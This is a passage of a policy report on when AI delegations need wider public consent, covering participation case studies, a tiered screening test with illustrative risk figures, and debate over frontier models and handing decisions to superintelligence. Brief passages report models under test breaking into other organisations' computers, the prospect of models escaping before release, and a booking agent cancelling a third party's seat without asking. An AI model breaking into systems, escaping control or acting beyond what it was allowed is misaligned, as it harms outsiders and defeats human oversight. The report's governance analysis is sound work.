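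New York City never gave the members of its automated decision systems task force a full list of the systems it used. In April 2019, two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that they couldn't make useful recommendations without real examples. The task force held public forums that spring, but members of the public knew even less than the task force did. The task force's report that November was general, and the mayor responded by creating a post to oversee algorithms. One member, Albert Fox Cahn, called the effort a spectacular failure in an article.

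The task force's failure may have contributed to a city law that has required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year since 2022. These reports give New Yorkers some of the information the task force lacked. But the city was already using the systems, so neither the task force nor the public had a say in whether to adopt them.

### A vote that needed 300 million people

In 2009, after an outcry over new terms of service, Facebook promised to let users vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users voted.

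In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish these votes and to share data more freely with businesses it owned, such as Instagram. The proposal wasn't about AI, but few technology companies have ever offered the public a binding vote on anything. Voting was open for a week in December. Of the 668,872 people who took part, 88% opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result fell far short of the threshold:

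668,872 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07% turnout, against the 30% required

The opponents would have needed roughly 450 times as many voters. Facebook ended the votes despite their opposition. It argued that the comment rule had rewarded quantity over quality, which was fair, since campaigners had encouraged people to post identical text. The low turnout may mean that most users didn't care, but under the turnout rule, anyone who never heard about the vote counted in the company's favour.

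### A thousand people and one principle

AI developers have since asked the public for advice without promising to follow it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave and to add their own. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a small experimental model.

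About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic already used. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well as a comparable model on language and maths, and showed less social bias. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts and without a public vote on its contents.

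The exercise therefore affected a product that millions of people used, but only through a principle that the company chose. OpenAI similarly gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic methods, and in 2025 it compared its rules for its models with the judgements of about 1,000 people from several countries. It changed some of the rules as a result, but again the company decided which suggestions to accept.

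In November 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened about 500 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Meta, Facebook's owner, took part with several other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal. The participants were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more wary of medical and financial ones, though they were more open to those if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. The companies hadn't committed to following this advice, and it's hard to trace any product decision to it. Requiring the user's approval also mainly protects users, not third parties like Ben.

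### Two formulas for public money

The US government's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool is sometimes cited as an algorithm that the public helped to shape. It determined which places counted as disadvantaged and so had priority for billions of dollars of federal money. The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns against the effects of past discrimination, and more than 2,600 others commented on it. Greenlining wanted data identifying redlined neighbourhoods, where lenders once refused loans because of residents' race. The version the White House published in November 2022 included data on redlining.

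It's less clear that the comments were responsible. Gore-Mann, Le and Ayyagari (2023), in *Making Participation in Algorithm-Assisted Decisionmaking in Climate Investments More Accessible and Equitable*, describe Greenlining's side of the process. People could send feedback about a particular area, but nobody had explained how that feedback might change the area's classification. The code was public, but commenters needed to know Python to understand it. Gore-Mann and colleagues still consider the process unusually open. The gains didn't last, because the Trump administration abandoned the tool in January 2025.

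Their second example is more convincing. The California commission that approved the driverless taxis also worked with a developer on a model to choose priority areas for broadband funding. Commenters had asked the commission to favour disadvantaged communities, but the model gave priority to places where investment would be profitable. Those areas had average scores of about 19 to 28 on the state's index of pollution and poverty, while the average for Black and Latino communities is above 65. There was a public outcry, and state legislators held several hearings. About a month later, the commission dropped the investment criteria and the priority areas.

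The comments the commission received before the model came out were not enough to change its decision. It gave way after legislators, who can change its powers, started asking questions.

### What went with real change

The cases differ in who could refuse, when people were heard and who ran the process:

| Case | Could those consulted refuse? | When they were heard | Who ran it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
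| San Francisco's streets | No | After the 2020 order, before the permits | State regulator | Little at first; new state rules later |
| San Francisco's airport | Yes, the airport could | Before service began | City-owned airport | A start in stages |
| Oakland | The council could, but residents couldn't | Before purchase or use | City council | Two bans, and conditions on use |
| New York | No | With the systems already running | City government | A reporting law later |
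| Facebook | Only with 30% turnout | Before the change | The company | Nothing |
| Anthropic | No | Before it trained an experimental model | The company and a nonprofit | One principle |
| Stanford's panel | No | With agents already on sale | University, with companies | Nothing traceable |
| Federal screening tool | No | While it was in draft | White House office | Redlining data, perhaps because of comments |
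| California broadband | No, but legislators had leverage | Before the money was spent | State regulator | It dropped the criteria |

Decisions changed most clearly where someone had a power to refuse that they could realistically use. Oakland's council can refuse by a majority vote at one meeting, while Facebook's users needed 300 million people to vote within a week. The effect of timing is harder to judge because most of these exercises came before some decision, though those in San Francisco still came too late.

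Whether the body hearing the public was independent of the delegator seems to have mattered less than one might expect. California's commission doesn't answer to Waymo, but it gave San Francisco almost nothing. Oakland's privacy commission is independent of the police, and the council overrode it on Flock. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own exercises and made changes, though only ones they were willing to make.

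This pattern could easily mislead, because a council that gives itself a veto over surveillance probably has members who already worry about it. Their concern may explain the bans more than the veto does. The two San Francisco cases make the best comparison, because they involve the same company and the same city. But the airport's decision came two years later, under a different mayor, when Waymo had a longer safety record.

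### Trust before protection

Critics say weak participation can be worse than none, because it makes a decision look legitimate without giving participants any power over it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, argued in 1969 that informing and consulting people is tokenism if they have no way to make officials listen. Her ladder of participation put tokenism in the middle and citizen control at the top. Some researchers now call tokenism in AI "participation-washing". For example, a company can announce that a thousand people helped write its principles, and customers may not ask who chose the final list.

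In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this risk in North Carolina, which published an AI plan in July 2026. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI advisory council, five before the plan came out and four afterwards. Some members were frank about who was missing. "The big gap is the average North Carolinian," one said. Another said there had been no young people, no activists and nobody to speak for communities that might object to a data centre nearby. A third member reported hearing more often from companies selling AI than from constituents.

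The protections have gaps as well. State agencies must keep lists of their AI systems and notify people the systems may affect. But the policy requiring this notice also states that it creates no enforceable right, so a claimant who isn't notified can't insist on notice. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gives people an AI-specific right to challenge a state decision or have it corrected. Benefits claimants still have their ordinary appeal. The strongest AI remedy in force lets people sue over sexual images made of them with AI, where the wrongdoer is an individual rather than a state agency.

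There may be an innocent explanation. The governor can order agencies to make a list, but only the legislature can create a right to sue, and several council members mentioned a shortage of staff. But several also said they had started from the need to build trust. Gaikwad and colleagues call the danger "legitimacy before protection", meaning that people may come to trust the state's use of AI, and legislators may assume the problem is solved, before anyone has a way to challenge a bad decision. They haven't shown that this is happening, and they interviewed no residents, so they can't say whether anyone feels falsely reassured.

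The state's plan calls for a way to send feedback on agencies' AI by December 2026 and for benefits programmes to disclose their use of AI by March 2027. The early emphasis on trust will look like a sensible first step if the feedback goes to an office that can correct a decision and the disclosure tells claimants how to appeal. If officials instead cite the plan as proof that people are protected, the critics will have a much stronger case.

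Defenders of weak participation reply that it brings out information worth having, even when officials ignore it at first. San Francisco's list of blocked fire engines supports them. The commission dismissed the list in 2023, but the problem it described was real, and California now has rules about it. Anthropic's thousand participants drew attention to disability, and New York's task force showed that outsiders couldn't find out which systems the city used.

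That reply works best for harms that people can see. Firefighters knew when a driverless car was in their way and whose car it was. A claimant whose payment stops may not know that a program selected their file, and so can't tell a public hearing about it.

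## Which AI delegations should need wider consent?

Most delegations to AI don't need a public hearing. If people like Ana had to consult the public before an agent changed a booking, few would delegate anything, and officials would have little time for the cases that deserve public debate, such as fraud scores and driverless fleets. Someone has to decide which delegations need wider consent, just as officials already decide which building projects need an environmental study.

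The test below is this report's own synthesis, and no legislature or court uses it. The idea of fair shares comes from Hansson, and the idea of irreparable harm comes from Steigleder and Hayenhjelm. The criteria of how many people are affected and whether the effects are reversible come partly from the EU's screening criteria.

### Five requirements and how to choose between them

| Requirement | What the delegator must do | What affected people can do |
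|---|---|---|
| No added procedure | Obey the ordinary law | Complain or sue afterwards |
| Notice with a route to challenge | Tell people that software made the decision, and name someone who can correct it | Get the decision reviewed |
| Comment with a reasoned reply | Publish the plan while it can still change, and answer objections | Argue against the plan |
| Decision by a representative body | Wait for approval from a body that represents the people at risk | Vote for the people who decide |
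| Consent | Wait for the affected person's agreement | Refuse |

Consent gives people the most power. A delegator must ask for it, even when little is at stake, if the delegation takes something that belongs to an identifiable person, such as their seat, their home or the use of their body, and that person could refuse without blocking what others are entitled to do. A large risk alone does not create this requirement. A community such as the Saramaka can hold the right to consent as a group.

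In all other cases, the answer depends on how badly the delegation could hurt the worst-hit person, whether anyone could repair the harm, and how many victims to expect. The expected number of victims is each person's chance of harm multiplied by the number of people exposed:

| Worst harm to one person | Fewer than one expected victim a year | One or more expected victims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to put right | No added procedure | Notice with a route to challenge |
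| Serious but repairable | Notice with a route to challenge | Comment with a reasoned reply |
| Death or other permanent harm | Comment with a reasoned reply | Decision by a representative body |

Two adjustments apply to serious and permanent harms. The requirement rises by one level if people can't reasonably avoid the risk and don't get a fair share of the benefits. It falls by one level, though never below notice, if a legislature that represents these people has considered this kind of risk and set terms for it. If both adjustments apply, they cancel out. The requirement can't rise from a representative decision to individual consent, because giving everyone at risk a veto would bring back the paralysis problem.

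The count has to cover every use of the same kind of system. Otherwise a company could divide a dangerous project into small ones, as in the case of the ten thousand villages that each approve the flights overhead. If nobody knows the probability, the delegator should use the highest estimate that a competent critic could defend. On Canada's form, a department that doesn't know gets the lowest score instead. The delegator should also publish its answers, since it has an interest in a low score.

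The cut-off of one victim a year is arbitrary, as a cut-off of ten would be. But a table prevents a department from offsetting a bad answer about harm with good answers about paperwork, as it could with a points total.

### A seat, a fraud score and a taxi

All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| Delegation | People exposed | Each person's chance of harm | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
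| Booking agents that change shared reservations | 10 million other travellers | 1 in 10,000 a year of losing a seat | 1,000 a year |
| A benefit-fraud score | 1 million claimants | 1 in 1,000 a year of wrongly losing a month's money | 1,000 a year |
| Driverless taxis in one city | 800,000 residents | 1 in 3.2 million a year of dying | 0.25 a year |
| Release of a frontier model | 8 billion people | 1 in 800 million of dying | 10 per release |

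**The booking agent.** A lost seat is usually a minor harm that money or another flight can fix, so if a thousand people a year lose seats, they should be told and given a way to challenge the decision. Ana can't provide either, but the agent's provider and the airline can, by sending Ben a message that explains what happened and whom to contact.

The seat also belongs to Ben, so the agent should have asked him before it cancelled anything. Ana might have lost her cheaper flight if he had refused, but she wasn't entitled to give up his seat to get it. Ben's mother has a smaller claim. The agent took nothing of hers and couldn't have known about her day off, so it didn't have to consult her.

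Suppose Ben had once told Ana to "sort out the flights". One reasonable person might think this covered the cancellation, while another might think it let her choose his flight but not leave him without one. The agent could settle this by texting Ben.

**The fraud score.** A month without income is serious, even if the agency later pays the money back, so the test starts with a requirement to take comments and give reasoned replies. Claimants can't avoid the score, because they have no other benefits office to go to. They don't get a veto, because their right to the money depends on the facts the agency is checking, and anyone committing fraud would refuse the check.

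Two scorers could reach very different results here. One might say that claimants benefit when the agency catches fraud, because this protects the fund they rely on, and that the legislature has passed a law allowing the checks. Those answers lower the requirement to giving notice. The other might say that taxpayers get the savings, and that the legislature approved fraud checks in general without considering the use of a score. Those answers raise the requirement to a decision by a representative body.

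Reading the statute and the debates on it would settle part of this dispute. The Dutch parliament had passed a law for SyRI, but legislators have little chance to judge the risk when a law lets the state keep its risk model secret. The agency may fairly object that publishing everything would teach people how to cheat, but it could withhold exact thresholds and still publish which data it uses and how often it flags honest people.

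Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis drives 50 million miles a year in a city and causes one death every 200 million miles. That is a quarter of a death a year, so residents should be able to comment and receive a reasoned reply. But if 20 cities have similar fleets, the total is five deaths a year and a representative body should decide. If a state legislature has already approved driverless cars and set terms for them, public comment with a reasoned reply is enough. Residents must then be heard while the decision can still change, which didn't happen in San Francisco.

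One scorer might object that the cars replace human drivers, who would cause, say, 0.625 deaths over the same distance, so the fleet saves lives and a hearing only delays it. The other might reply that cheap taxis also create new journeys, and that a taxi may kill a pedestrian whom a human driver would not have hit. With these figures, deaths fall as long as at least 40% of the taxis' miles replace human driving. Researchers can measure that share once the fleet is running, which should help the scorers narrow their disagreement.

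### Ten expected deaths again

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The last row of the table shows the view of someone fairly relaxed about the danger, who thinks releasing one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that kills ten million people. This comes to ten expected deaths, as many as under Endörfer's flight paths. Each person's risk is 800 times smaller than the common one-in-a-million threshold, but under the test a representative body should still decide.

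A much more worried person might put the chance that everyone dies at 1%. That makes 80 million expected deaths, eight million times as many, but the test gives the same answer. The answer would change only for someone who believed that the chance of a disaster on the smaller scale was below one in ten million, and few developers talk as if they believe that. People can therefore agree that the public's representatives should make the decision about a frontier model, even if they disagree enormously about what that decision should be.

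People scoring the case could still disagree about whether to judge a single release or the whole series. Many small steps can lead to a very dangerous model even if no single step looks important. At each step, the developer may say that its new model is hardly more dangerous than the last one, so releasing it adds almost no risk. It seems better to judge the series, and to make a new decision when a model gains an ability that could kill many people.

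Some also object to treating the risk as a fixed number. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. Someone who trusts a developer's safeguards will therefore give a lower figure than someone who doesn't. That is a good reason for a representative body to set conditions instead of just voting yes or no. The body is still needed, because the people at risk also have an interest in how the developer builds the model.

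Training is harder to classify than release. One scorer might let a company train freely because a model can't hurt outsiders until customers can use it. The other could point out that in the summer of 2026, models under test broke into other organisations' computers. Most training runs produce less capable models, and for those, notifying a regulator may be enough. If the developer expects the model to be able to escape or help build weapons, wider consent should come before training, since the model could escape or be stolen before its release.

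Finally, they might disagree about whether a legislature has already dealt with the matter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A European could reasonably say that a legislature has therefore set terms, so the requirement drops to public comment with a reasoned reply. Another could answer that the Act covers how developers must manage the danger but doesn't settle whether they may create it. Either way, the European Parliament can't accept a risk on behalf of people in India or Brazil.

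No existing body represents everyone. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly, as part of a plan in which the public would set AI's rules and own governing stakes in the most powerful companies. That is a long way off, and a more realistic start might be for the legislature of the developer's home country to decide, with other governments notified and able to comment, much as they are under the Espoo Convention.

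### Asking permission to build AGI

The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that companies should get the public's permission before building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, a system that can do any mental work at least as well as an ordinary person. Samuel relied on the Roman maxim behind the all-affected principle. The argument doesn't cover narrow tools, such as software that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they don't pose a risk of wiping people out or ruling over them. Under this proposal, voters would decide broad questions, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, and wouldn't have to write technical standards.

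Lazar and Pascal (2024) had made a similar case a few months earlier in *AGI and Democracy*. They complained that the debate was all about guardrails, which assume that somebody will build the technology, and they wanted a democratic "greenlight" first. They also doubted that a company could supply one by consulting the public. They argued that the company would still choose the questions, and that once investors had put in tens of billions of dollars, the investors' interests would override the public's whenever the two conflicted. They wanted public bodies to oversee private research and to develop AI of their own.

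The debate has become angrier since then. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that Amodei wants democratic control of a technology he has already decided to build. Lovely considers asking a thousand Americans to help revise the principles for Claude closer to market research than to democracy. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres calls the whole project a form of tyranny. Torres also misreports Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly as a 25% chance that AI kills everyone.

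The developers accept much of this in principle. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) endorsed the idea that humanity should determine its own future and called for great scrutiny of anyone trying to build AGI. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) notes that OpenAI has since called for key decisions to go through democratic processes. Daly wants that idea taken seriously where whole communities share the resources involved.

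The case for wider consent is weakest on procedure. In his Daily Maverick column *Crossed Wires*, Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a vote on AI but admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". "Should companies build AGI?" would be a poor question, because the answer may depend on when, how and under whose control. A legislature, or a citizens' assembly that reports to one, can deal with such conditions much better than a referendum.

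### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

People often reply that the public has already agreed, because ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022 and nobody forced them to sign up. Samuel answered that many users know little about the technology's drawbacks, that some use it only because they fear falling behind at work, and that people can like a chatbot without wanting AGI.

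Some of this is overstated. People buy plenty of things without knowing all the drawbacks, and a student who finds a chatbot helpful has made a real choice. Widespread use is also decent evidence that people benefit, which counts in the developer's favour under the test. But it shows at most that users accept the current product and its risks, not that they accept a much more powerful successor.

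The reply fails for non-users. If two billion people used chatbots, the other six billion would have agreed to nothing, just as Ana's click couldn't bind Ben. Consent also requires a way to refuse, and avoiding the product isn't one, because a model that helps a terrorist make a virus endangers people who have never used ChatGPT as much as it endangers regular users. A worried user who closes their account is no safer either.

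### What Americans say they want

The AP-NORC Center, a research group run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (for all three findings, see Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

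The poll's margin of error is 2.9 points, so the majority is not in doubt, but it is harder to say what that majority wants. Torres predicts that voters would probably end the whole endeavour, but someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down, and half the country cares a lot about innovation. A poll also can't replace a decision, because respondents haven't heard the other side or had to choose between a cure and a danger. Although this poll covers only one country, it undermines the claim that the public has quietly agreed to the present pace.

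### Driving a car and running a country

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to driverless cars. They argue that once the figures show the cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that refusing to hand over other decisions that AI makes better may even be wrong.

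Mills recalled Amodei saying in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though Amodei had also said that people should keep control of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

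Amodei replied the same day. Castro quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He also complained that Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

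Amodei and his critics now nearly agree on the principle. The comparison with cars is weak because a better decision-maker may still have no right to decide, like Stone and Mittelstadt's gifted investor. Also, almost everyone wants fewer crashes, but people agree less on how to share out a country's wealth, so there is no agreed measure for showing that a machine would do it better.

The distinction between governing and completing a task is of limited help because some tasks are both. Deciding a disability benefit claim is a task, but it is also an act of government affecting the claimant. A ministry could hand thousands of such tasks to AI, each with a good safety record, without anyone proposing that AI should govern. Lazar and Pascal feared that people would drift into this absent-mindedly. They expected people to let AI carry out the rules, then choose which problems to work on, and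 finally set society's priorities.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already takes it for granted that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people expect this because they think it "inevitable", not because they think it good. Under the screening test, a legislature should therefore periodically review all of a government's AI delegations together, since separate approvals could add up to a handover nobody voted for.

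In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. That may well be wise, but the companies would still be the ones deciding. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same problem in September about Amodei's plan to slow down, asking whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

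### The cost of waiting

Seeking wider consent takes time that sick people may not have. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Patients are third parties to a decision to delay, and they are not consulted about it any more than everyone else is consulted about a decision to go ahead.

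Whether waiting is worth it depends partly on how many people the feared disaster would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people would die because a year's delay made cures arrive later. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the delay would have to lower the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 8,000 to save lives on balance. If it would kill ten million, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than ten percentage points, which is a lot to expect. People who worry about extinction and people who worry about a bad cyberattack can therefore reach opposite conclusions about waiting, even if they agree on the facts about medicine.

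The delay also has to achieve something, and Amodei himself has come to think that it could. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used it to make AI safer. So this objection is more a reason to set deadlines and let patients' groups speak than to leave the decision to a company. It has more force against hearings on driverless taxis, where the gain from going ahead may be nearly certain and the danger is small.

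### Hold-outs and rivals

If everyone at risk had to agree, one person could block a cure for cancer or demand a huge payment for agreeing. The test avoids this by giving people a right of refusal only over what is their own, so Ben can protect his seat but can't veto a model.

A treaty that required every country's agreement before anyone trained a large model could bring the problem back among governments, since any one of them could block the training or sell its vote. Countries could decide by a large majority instead, but then some people would bear a risk their government had voted against. The majority would owe those people fair terms, but no insurance could cover the worst disasters, so opposition from a large minority should count heavily against accepting the risk.

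Competition is a harder objection. If American companies stop to ask for wider consent, Chinese ones may not, and Amodei warns that not building the technology may put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". If a rival would release an equally dangerous model six months later whatever Americans decide, refusing permission would only delay the danger by six months, and perhaps leave the model to a worse developer.

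That is a serious reason for a legislature to say yes, but it doesn't explain why the company should decide instead. Elected representatives can take China into account too, and governments are better placed than companies to negotiate with it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan, who observes that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

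Samuel pointed out that people have held back other technologies. Scientists paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, nobody is openly cloning humans, and treaties ban biological weapons and nuclear weapons in orbit. These examples are weaker precedents for AI than Samuel suggested, because cloning offers a country little advantage and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it. An agreement on AI would need inspections that a determined government couldn't easily evade.

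Domestic agreement on limits looks more possible now that Amodei and Altman both say they want them. But private agreements are legally risky, as the customers' antitrust suit over slowing down shows. Congress could remove much of that risk by setting the limits itself, and the public could then hold Congress responsible for them.

### Don't elected governments decide already?

Legislatures set the rules for many delegations, such as those involving benefits and roads, and the test is less strict where they have considered the danger. Officials have also begun to pay attention to frontier models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities.

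But officials who make requests case by case aren't applying terms set by a legislature, and a legislature that has passed no law hasn't approved the risk. The company can refuse a request, the public may not learn the reasons, and the next president can stop asking. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that even Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory.

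Amodei has given a different reason for caution. Lovely quotes him as saying in February that representative governments might one day help to shape Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are slow. He told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several democracies, though it would take years. Detailed rules for a model probably change too fast for a parliament to write, but a parliament can still decide what dangers are acceptable and leave the details to a regulator, as it does with medicines.

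Many voters may not find this reassuring. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.
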